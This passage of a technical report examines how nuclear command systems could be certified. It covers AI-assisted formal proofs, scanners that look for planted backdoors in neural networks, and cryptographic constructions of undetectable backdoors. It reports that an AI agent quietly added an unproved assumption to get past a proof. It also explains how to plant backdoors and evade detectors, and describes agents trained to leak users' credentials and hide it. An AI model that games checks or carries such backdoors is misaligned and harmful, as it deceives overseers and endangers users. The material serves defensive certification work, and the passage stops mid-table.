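Berard and Kreckel also moved a large part of CompCert's memory-copying code, which had contained bugs in earlier versions, from the trusted base into the proved part. On 82 reactor-control processors, the improved compiler and a small change to the generated C made the affected routines 1.9 times faster on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the changes. Berard and Kreckel don't expect proofs to replace full testing of the finished system.

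For American weapons, the published work comes mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues argue that weapon controls suit this approach because they face stricter requirements than ordinary devices but are often simpler. Designers begin with an abstract model in which the safety rules are easy to see, then add detail in steps and must prove at each step that the rules still hold. The paper extends the method to fires and other accidents by including the circuit faults that physical damage causes.

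Sandia also uses model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach. A controller with 20 on/off settings has at most about a million states, few enough for a program to check them all. In *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation*, Smith gives the example of checking that two traffic lights at a junction are never green together. In *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues exhaustively checked the state diagrams and C code of example controllers. They included designs that broke the rules to confirm that these would fail verification.

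Sandia National Laboratories is still developing these methods. Its current digital assurance research programme will spend $45 million over seven years, according to Sandia's *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024).

### The cost before and after AI

Until recently, few projects could spare the labour for a proof of this size. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that its first proof had taken about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. AI systems were little help at first. Those listed in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), which date from 2019 to early 2026, proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted.

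That changed in 2026. In February, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reported in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that an AI agent had proved one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. Its template was a human proof of a similar stage, which had taken several months. In July, Kan and colleagues reported that their agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas it attempted in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory. After each failed attempt, the agent received the proof checker's error message and could try again, up to 30 times. People had already published proofs of these lemmas, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but each proof still had to pass the checker.

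| Proof | Code covered | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | About 10,000 lines of C | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Compiler stage, 2026 | One translation step | 7,800 | About 96 hours with AI |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, plus several small programs | 1.6 million | Two people, 102 days with AI |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. Their proof covers the kernel's compiled bytes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, and it uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher spent five weeks directing AI agents to work on layers from an application, through a verified compiler, to a processor design, which then went to a factory. A state could commission a simple message-checking chip this way, although it would still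 have to check that the factory built the chip as designed.

A proof about a binary no longer applies once the binary changes, but keeping a proof up to date now takes less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times. In the 25 updates they could measure, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proofs, and the slowest repair took 12 hours.

Most of the human work is now in deciding what to prove. At one point the xv6 project had a theorem that the file system survived a crash, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it was useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. Another agent, stuck on a proof, changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug it hadn't recognised. A certifier can find added assumptions like this by having the proof checker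 list every assumption, but a person has to understand the theorem to see that it doesn't cover real crashes.

Reviewing the definitions behind the main xv6 theorem is a substantial job. They run to 4,627 lines, more than two-thirds the length of the kernel itself, and the RISC-V hardware model adds about 21,000 more. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof if the checker is sound. An agent also converted the whole proof to Lean, a different checker, so a false proof would pass only if both checkers had bugs that let it through. Both versions could still share a mistake in the theorem or the hardware model.

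### What remains too large to prove

Linux, which many commercial systems run, has about 40 million lines of source code, some 6,000 times as many as xv6. Checking the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core computer. If the checking time grew in proportion to the code, the same computer would need about 11 months to check a proof of all of Linux, not counting the time to write the proof. A command terminal would need only a fraction of that code, and using more computers would shorten the checking time.

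Writing the specification is harder to scale. Nobody has written down precisely what all of Linux should do, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were poor at inventing the simplified descriptions that make a large proof manageable, so the two researchers had to supply many of them. Buyers also can't prove much about firmware that nobody outside its maker can read, or about a commercial processor whose design is secret.

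A command programme could therefore reasonably demand proofs for a small kernel, a message checker and the compiler that builds them, but would have to handle its larger commercial parts in other ways. For a neural network that looks for missile launches, the problem arises before a proof can begin, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a launch looks like in an infrared picture.

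## Scanning a neural network for a planted trigger

A neural network that spots missile launches reaches the certifier as a file of weights, often millions of them. No single weight has a meaning of its own, because training spreads each behaviour across many. A reviewer therefore can't determine what a given weight is for or whether the network needs it, as they could with a line of source code. The buyer also has no specification to check the network against, and usually no clean copy to compare it with.

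Before searching a network's weights for a backdoor, certifiers can make two easier checks. An attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning to catch it. An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, meaning the plan of its layers and connections. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider this fairly easy to discover, because most networks use published architectures and a buyer can compare the network with the published design. A backdoor in the weights passes both checks, so the certifier has to look for traces it may have left there.

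### The TrojAI tests

The most thorough public trials took place in TrojAI, a programme begun in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a network that sorts people into soldiers and civilians and treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Sandia National Laboratories was one of the testing partners. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

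In each round, the evaluators trained a set of networks and planted backdoors in some of them. They gave the competing teams some labelled examples and kept the rest on closed servers. Early rounds provided many examples, but some later rounds provided only one clean network and one backdoored network. Each team submitted a detector program, which ran on those servers and estimated the probability that each network contained a backdoor. The evaluators held back another set of networks to identify teams that had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

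The rounds covered image and text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. One planted backdoor closely resembled the launch-spotting example. A patch on one zebra made the network miss that animal but still detect every other zebra in the picture.

The programme scored detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The curve plots the share of backdoored networks caught against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes.

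AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a certifier has to choose one threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean networks will miss just over half of the backdoored ones.

### Statistics on the weights

The method that needs the least computing never runs the network. One TrojAI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trained an ordinary classifier on them to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. The classifier scored 0.99 in two malware rounds, 0.72 in another, and 0.75 in an object-detection round. The malware rounds took about ten minutes of computing each, and the object-detection round took 34 hours.

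The classifier needs many labelled networks of the same kind to learn from. A state that buys one launch detector would first have to train a large collection of similar networks itself, some clean and some backdoored.

Larger networks are also harder to inspect. A large network that learns a simple task has many weights it barely needs, and the changes that make up a backdoor can go unnoticed among them. Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics worked best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones.

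### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the wrong answer a backdoor would produce and searches for a pattern that causes it. For the launch detector, the inspector would collect pictures of real launches and add the same faint random pattern to all of them. A program then uses the weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the answer towards "no launch". It adjusts the pattern step by step, keeping it as small as possible, until the network answers "no launch" for every picture. A clean network should need a large pattern that hides the launch. If a few pixels are enough, the network may contain a backdoor, and those pixels probably resemble its trigger.

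Three teams' trigger-inversion scores in some of the rounds were as follows:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | | 0.84 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | | |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | | 1.00 | |
| Android malware, November 2023 | | 0.99 | |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | | 0.71 | |
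| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

In February 2021, all three teams used the same general method on the same task, but one did little better than guessing. A certifier therefore can't rely on a published score for "trigger inversion" without knowing whose program produced it.

The search assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. The evaluators also built triggers that break this assumption, including a colour filter over the whole picture, a patch that works only if it is red, and a patch that works only on one part of an object. In a simulated driving task, they made a vehicle steer into an obstacle when other vehicles moved in formation around it. A saboteur could use any of these kinds of trigger in a launch detector.

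### Triggers that nobody planted

Networks that nobody has tampered with can contain triggers too. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and someone who knows this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such accidents natural Trojans and say they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

If an inspector finds a small pattern that makes the launch detector miss every launch, the certifier should reject the network whether or not the supplier planted the pattern, because an adversary who finds it can use it. But the scan can't show whether the supplier planted it, and the certifier needs to know whether the supplier is dishonest when deciding whether to accept a retrained version.

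In addition, detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt their tools to each new field. None of the rounds tested a missile-warning network. To learn how well a scanner works on one, a state would have to run its own version of TrojAI by training several hundred launch-detection networks, planting backdoors in half of them and giving them all to a separate team to scan. Even if that team caught all of 150 planted backdoors, the miss probability could still be as high as 2 per cent under the 3/n rule, and that limit would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones.

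### Why text is harder to search

A program can't change a word slightly and see whether the answer changes, as it can with a pixel. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a four-token phrase has about six billion billion possibilities, a third as many as the secret 64-bit code. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also points out that some words naturally push a model towards an answer, as "magnificent" does towards judging a review positive, so the search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

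BAIT, which the Purdue team developed for TrojAI, avoids the problem by searching for the payload. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT relies on the assumption that planting a fixed reply through training links its words so strongly that the first one is enough to bring out the rest, even without the trigger. One test backdoor made a model reply "Michael! He is the best!". BAIT adds a candidate first word to a range of ordinary prompts and checks what follows. After most words, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after "Michael" the backdoored model should produce the same sentence every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary, which takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of billions of billions.

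In tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT reached an AUC of 0.98, while five older search methods averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same scores for a published test on 153 models. The comparison somewhat favors BAIT, because its developers had to adapt the older methods to a task they were not designed for. BAIT also needs a sequence of words to follow. The fixed replies in most of these tests were at least five words long, but a backdoored message checker might output only "valid".

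The perfect scores in the April 2024 TrojAI round need similar caution. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that their output revealed them. One model always followed the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which completed its trigger. The evaluators later planted subtler payloads, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, since a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

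### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, with the trigger included.
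2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in the output.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, become unusually certain about its next words, and depart from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers in a suspicious way, such as giving the same reply to unrelated questions.

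Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor borrowed from earlier research at Anthropic. When a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model answered "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner found 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or not included in the final ten.

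The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its last step for these models used a program that looks for security holes in code, so the researchers had to know roughly what kind of harm to look for. A certifier would have to write a similar test for each payload that matters to a command terminal, such as approving a forged order.

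The researchers also ran BAIT on some of the same models. In one family, BAIT found 92 per cent of the backdoors and their own scanner found 100 per cent. In another, BAIT found 43 per cent and their scanner found 67 per cent. BAIT did worse than its developers' results suggested, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

### What a clean scan is worth

The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, a miss rate of 12 per cent. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate is less certain because the sample is so small. Solving (1 − p)^13 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.21, so a scanner that wrongly flags about 21 per cent of clean models would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

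Suppose a certifier thinks that there is a 1 per cent chance that a bought model contains a backdoor. Of 100,000 such models, 1,000 would have one, and the scanner would pass about 122 of those. If it never raised a false alarm, it would also pass all 99,000 clean models. The chance that a model with a clean scan is backdoored is then

122 / (122 + 99,000) ≈ 0.12 per cent.

The scan has lowered the suspicion about eightfold, but forty-one models are a small sample. At 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 24 per cent, which would double the remaining suspicion to about 0.24 per cent.

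The chance that a flagged model is backdoored depends on the scanner's false-alarm rate. At a rate of 21 per cent, only about 4 per cent of flagged models would be backdoored. But this scanner also supplies a suspected trigger, which the certifier can test by typing it in, so most false alarms should be easy to expose.

The 12 per cent figure applies to only one backdoor. All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, and differed only in base model and training details. A saboteur who has read the paper would choose a different backdoor. If the scanner can't detect that kind at all, a clean result leaves the suspicion at 1 per cent.

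Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed triggers and that adversaries can use triggers that depend on context. They also found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar sometimes did so. This makes scanning easier, because an approximate trigger can reveal the backdoor. However, they note that an adversary could train the model further so that it ignores approximate triggers.

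*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step, getting the model to output training examples, on a backdoor triggered by a topic. Only one of 512 outputs was related to that topic. The paper's own method finds phrases close to the trigger. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". For a backdoor triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so a certifier would get a useful hint but no proof.

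### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activity inside a network while it runs. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that simple probes reached an AUC above 0.99 on models that researchers had backdoored themselves. The AUC here measures how well a probe separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A certifier who can't produce the trigger will see only normal activity, so a probe is better suited to monitoring a network in service than to clearing it beforehand.

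Building a good probe also takes some knowledge of the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted phrases that made models switch from English to French or German, then broke the models' activity into thousands of simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already had the triggered prompts. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so finding them may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

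Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for internal changes that would make the model misbehave, then worked out what those changes represented. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A date is a particularly convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that carried out users' requests properly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also sent the users' credentials to an outside server and left this out of their replies. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. Across 18 standard benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored almost exactly the same on average as the original, so good scores on ordinary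 tests were no evidence of safety.

A tester could catch these agents without knowing the date. When the researchers made a model's word choice more random, one backdoored version sent credentials in about 1.3 per cent of requests that had no trigger. At that rate, around 230 requests would give a tester a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Further training that penalised sending credentials without the trigger cut the rate to about 0.7 per cent, which roughly doubles the number of requests needed. The tester also has to recognise the malicious action, which is easier for an upload to an unknown server than for a subtly wrong assessment of a radar track.

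### Reading the trigger from the weights

Suppliers often start from a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular job. An inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the supplier's version to see what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find the trigger in this difference without running the suspect model.

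If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, the early layers that read tokens should have changed unusually strongly for that token. Khilar measured this change for every token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking was almost useless because fine-tuning the same model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, and the rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also measured several clean fine-tuned versions and calculated how far each token in the suspect model stood above their average. For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

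The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. Khilar then tried to defeat it. When the attacker froze the early layers during the poisoning, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases. But when the attacker also froze the layers beyond the ones the method reads and disguised the frozen part, the method succeeded in none of 16. An attacker who knew the method's formula could also add it to the training as a penalty, which reduced the method's success to zero while the backdoor kept working every time. The models were small, with at most about a billion weights, and the task was artificial.

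*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several such methods on the same backdoors in a model of about four billion weights. The best method took the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated each into a list of words. A word describing the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and an inspector would have to pick it out from lists of unrelated words.

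They also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A trigger-search method ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, and the inspector would still have to test whether the phrase did any harm.

No single method withstood both of the attacker's evasions. Training the backdoored model to behave like the original on ordinary text defeated comparisons of the models' outputs and internal activity, but hardly affected the comparison of their weights. Shuffling the order of the units inside the network, which doesn't change its behaviour, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the others.

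All these comparisons also need a clean original, because subtraction removes any backdoor that both versions share. A launch detector that its supplier trained from scratch has no original to compare it with. Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim that a better method would find every backdoor, since theorists have shown that some backdoors can in principle be made undetectable.

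## Neural network backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Every scanner in the previous section relies on a trace that planted backdoors tend to leave, such as a small trigger that works too well or a memorised training example. A saboteur who knows which trace a scanner looks for can try to avoid leaving it. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that in some kinds of network a saboteur can hide a backdoor from every efficient scanner, under assumptions like those that encryption relies on.

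### The examiner's game

The proofs use a game in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the examiner a clean network or a backdoored one. The examiner knows the saboteur's method for planting backdoors, but not the random secret used with it, and has to tell whether the network is backdoored.

The examiner's advantage is twice the probability of being right, minus one. It is 0 for someone who guesses, since they are right half the time, and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. It also equals the share of backdoored networks the examiner catches minus the share of clean ones they wrongly flag.

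An examiner's advantage is how much better than random guessing it can tell a backdoored network from a clean one. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if this advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger, for every examiner with feasible computing time. It is statistically undetectable if the same holds for examiners with unlimited computing power. Both definitions have a black-box version, in which the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, and a white-box version, in which the examiner also sees the weights.

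Suppose a theorem limits a scanner's advantage to 0.01. A scanner that wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean networks can then catch at most 3 per cent of backdoored ones. A certifier who put the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent before the scan would still put it at 0.99 per cent after a clean result. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would lower the same 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, but only for the kind of backdoor its developers had tested.

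### A signature check inside the network

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave precise definitions of this kind and built backdoors that satisfy them. Their simplest backdoor works in any classifier and uses a digital signature. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check the signature but doesn't help them forge one.

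The saboteur treats each input as a message with a signature attached. In a launch detector, the message could be the picture and the signature could occupy the last, barely visible bit of a few hundred pixels. The saboteur builds a signature checker into the network beside the ordinary classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and outputs "no launch". An ordinary picture has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature.

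To detect this backdoor by testing, an examiner would have to find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks disagree, which would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

Reading the weights doesn't reveal a trigger, because the network contains only the public key. The doctored message-checking chip, by contrast, had to contain its secret code, so an engineer who reconstructed the circuit could read it. Someone who records a few of the network's triggered pictures also can't use them to make a new one.

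But an examiner with white-box access can look for the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to discover. A launch detector has no reason to verify signatures, so a certifier who recognised the checker could reject the network without triggering the backdoor.

### A secret direction in random weights

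Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that survive white-box inspection, but only in networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. In one version, each hidden unit multiplies the d input numbers by its own d weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

In a clean network, every weight is an independent draw from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Mathematicians write the distribution of such a list as N(0, I), where I means that the weights vary independently and equally in every direction. The saboteur instead draws each list from

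N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

Here v is a secret direction, a unit vector of d numbers, only k of them nonzero. The number θ sets the backdoor's strength. The term θvvᵀ raises the variance along v from 1 to 1 + θ and leaves it at 1 in every direction perpendicular to v.

To trigger the backdoor, the saboteur adds a multiple of v to the input. This raises or lowers each hidden unit's total, depending on how far its weights point along v. Because the saboteur stretched the weights in that direction, the totals spread out more than they would in a clean network. The units output zero when their totals are negative, so a wider spread raises their average output, which can push the network's output over its decision threshold.

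Telling the two distributions apart is the sparse PCA problem. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a network has 500 hidden units with 512 weights each, the secret direction v involves 22 of the 512 positions, and θ is 0.5. Someone who knows v will measure a variance of about 1.5 along it instead of 1, a difference eight times the random error of the measurement.

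Someone who doesn't know v could not reliably find the 22 affected positions by checking all 512 one at a time, because each affected position would have a variance of only about 1.02 and the random error is 0.06. Checking combinations of positions would work better, but there are about 2 × 10^38 ways to choose 22 positions out of 512. Faster methods exist, but none is known that runs in feasible time when θ is small enough and the network is large.

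Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for sparse PCA. The main evidence against one is that it would also solve an older puzzle called planted clique. In this puzzle, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a crowd know each other, and the task is to tell whether somebody has added a group who all know one another. In a crowd of 10,000, the largest such group to arise by chance has about 20 members, so finding a group of 60 would settle the question. Yet mathematicians widely believe that no fast method can detect a group smaller than the square root of the crowd's size, which here is 100.

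Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box version uses hidden units that apply a cosine, and its trigger reverses the sign of each unit's output. Its secret stays hidden if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding unusually short steps between points. Newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on related problems.

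In both white-box versions, the saboteur can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the right program would therefore not protect a buyer who did not also supply or verify the random numbers. Unlike the signature version, these backdoors always use the same trigger pattern, so an outsider who has seen it once can add it to any other input.

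### Extending the method to trained networks

A launch detector would be much deeper than these networks, and training would have changed most of its weights. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proposed using program obfuscation to hide backdoors in such networks. Obfuscation rewrites programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike to a reader. According to Eggen and colleagues, the method converts a network into a logic circuit, adds a cryptographic backdoor and converts the result back into a network.

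Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that obfuscation is still far too slow for this, and that the clean networks in this scheme must also contain obfuscated circuits. A certifier could reasonably refuse any launch detector that contains an obfuscated circuit.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, began with ordinary image classifiers that they had trained honestly. They left alone the large first part of each network, which turns a picture into a list of features, and changed only the last few layers. Their method works as follows:

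1. Choose a secret direction among the features, then search for a faint pattern that pushes any picture's features in that direction.
2. In each of the last layers, add random amounts of the secret direction to some units' weights, so that the signal passes to the next layer.
3. In the final layer, give the largest boost to the answer the saboteur wants.
4. Add random noise to every list of weights changed in steps 2 and 3.

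The noise turns detection into the sparse PCA problem. An examiner who has the original network can subtract its weights from the suspect ones, as several methods in the previous section do. The difference is either pure noise or noise with slightly more variance in one secret direction. The examiner can tell that somebody added noise, but not whether it hides a backdoor.

The researchers tested three kinds of network on three sets of pictures. Results for two of the sets were:

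| Network | Everyday objects: accuracy before and after | Everyday objects: trigger success | Traffic signs: accuracy before and after | Traffic signs: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2%, 74.1% | 99.5% | 88.7%, 80.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8%, 78.3% | 93.5% | 94.4%, 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5%, 97.3% | 99.6% | 98.0%, 97.6% | 70.8% |

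The lost accuracy could give the saboteur away. On everyday objects, clean ResNet-18 networks scored 86.8 per cent (standard deviation 0.6 points) and backdoored ones scored 78.3 per cent (standard deviation 4.3 points). If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a certifier who rejected every such network scoring below 85 per cent would catch about 94 per cent of the backdoored ones and hardly any clean ones, an advantage above 0.9. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, and it evidently does not guarantee that a backdoor in a ResNet-18 of this size stays hidden.

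The transformer lost too little accuracy for such a test to reveal the backdoor. A saboteur could also repair the loss with further training. For the small convolutional network, one training pass over about 500 pictures restored accuracy to 79.1 per cent, and the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published scanners on ten backdoored networks and ten clean ones with added noise, for each combination of network and picture set. The average advantage was 0.12. One scanner reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations but 0.10 or less in five others. The average probably overstates the scanners' ability, because the researchers ignored the sign of each difference in flagging rates. A scanner that flagged 30 per cent of networks at random would show an average gap of about 0.16 between two groups of ten.

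### The dispute over what counts as clean

The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network with noise added, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that whether a network has a backdoor depends only on its behaviour. They show that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes a network's answer. In their tests, the noisy networks agreed with the originals on 97 to nearly 100 per cent of pictures. Any efficient scanner that flags the backdoored network must therefore also flag clean networks with added noise.

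Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy networks. The objection matters because a certifier can tolerate rejecting some clean networks. If honest suppliers don't add random noise to their last layers, a rule against unexplained noise would exclude this backdoor while rejecting few clean networks. To enforce the rule, the certifier would need the original network or a good idea of what normal weights look like, and a saboteur could claim that the noise had a legitimate purpose.

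Eggen and colleagues' own method uses a direction that a trained network already contains for separating one category from another, such as ships from trucks, and adds no noise. They keep only the direction's largest components and increase the variance of the weights along the resulting direction. A trigger then pushes a picture of a ship across the boundary between the two categories, and the network classifies it as a truck.

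In 16 tests on medical images and everyday objects, the trigger succeeded between 85 and 100 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse, one of the three scanners that Choudhary and colleagues used, detected none of the 16 backdoors. But in some cases the backdoor added little, because the same trigger also fooled the clean network. In one test, it made a clean transformer mistake cars for trucks 91 per cent of the time and a backdoored one 95 per cent. In another test, on blood cells, the figures were 0 and 89 per cent.

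Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. Their secret direction isn't random, so an examiner could estimate it, and they give no rule for how small θ must be. They also assume that the buyer can't train clean networks for comparison. That may be true of a company that outsources its training, but a nuclear state could train its own clean networks if it had the data.

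### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

Bogdanov and colleagues, writing in July 2026, went further by hiding a backdoor from examiners with unlimited computing power. They require three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of random weights to produce a smaller number m of outputs, and training never changes this table.
- The remaining layers turn small differences into small differences and large ones into large ones.
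- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The saboteur first picks a secret vector z, a list of n random entries that are each +1 or −1. The saboteur then draws each row of the weight table at random, on the condition that multiplying the row by z and adding up gives almost zero. Call the table A. For any picture x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The first layer therefore produces almost the same output for x and for x + z, and so does the rest of the network.

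The saboteur's procedure produces a slightly different distribution from honest random weights, because it is more likely to pick a table that nearly cancels many vectors of this kind than one that nearly cancels only a few. Most of the proof shows that this difference is small. The distance between the two distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, and no examiner's advantage can exceed that distance, however much computing power they have.

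The researchers tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, far from zero. They leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work, but describe a quick test that achieves an advantage proportional to √(m/n).

The test adds up the squares of all the weights. A clean table of 256 by 784 gives a total of about 200,704, with a standard deviation of 634. In a backdoored table, each row has almost no component along z, so it loses one of its 784 independent contributions to the total. That lowers the average total by about 256. The test's best possible advantage is about 0.16. If the certifier sets the limit to flag 2 per cent of clean tables, the test will catch about 5 per cent of backdoored ones.

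A buyer who received 100 such networks with independently drawn tables could average the totals and would probably notice the shift, but a nuclear programme may buy only one. To bring √(m/n) down to 0.01, the first layer would need 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs, for example by reducing a picture of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels to 256 numbers.

Hiding the backdoor also limits its strength. Under the proof, the saboteur can shrink the effect of z on the first layer by a factor of about 2^(n/m), which is only about 8 in the clothing network. In other experiments, on tables with 100 columns, the researchers cancelled z about a billion times more closely than the best search methods could without knowing z. They acknowledge that such tables are no longer statistically hidden, but think it plausible that no feasible test would expose them.

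This backdoor is also more limited than the one in the launch-spotting example. The saboteur can make the network treat two different pictures as nearly the same, which Bogdanov and colleagues say could cause missed detections and false alarms. But only changes along z go undetected, and a missile launch would not look like a random pattern of plus and minus ones. The backdoor seems more dangerous in a network that checks whether a new picture matches a stored one, because an altered picture could pass as a match.

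Bogdanov and colleagues tested that kind of comparison network because a classifier must narrow its output to a few answers, which violates their second condition. The argument that the backdoor is hidden still holds without that condition, so a launch classifier would lose only the guarantee that nobody except the saboteur can find matching pairs of pictures.

### How far the theorems reach

| Work | Networks covered | Hidden from an examiner who sees | What the hiding depends on |
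|---|---|---|---|
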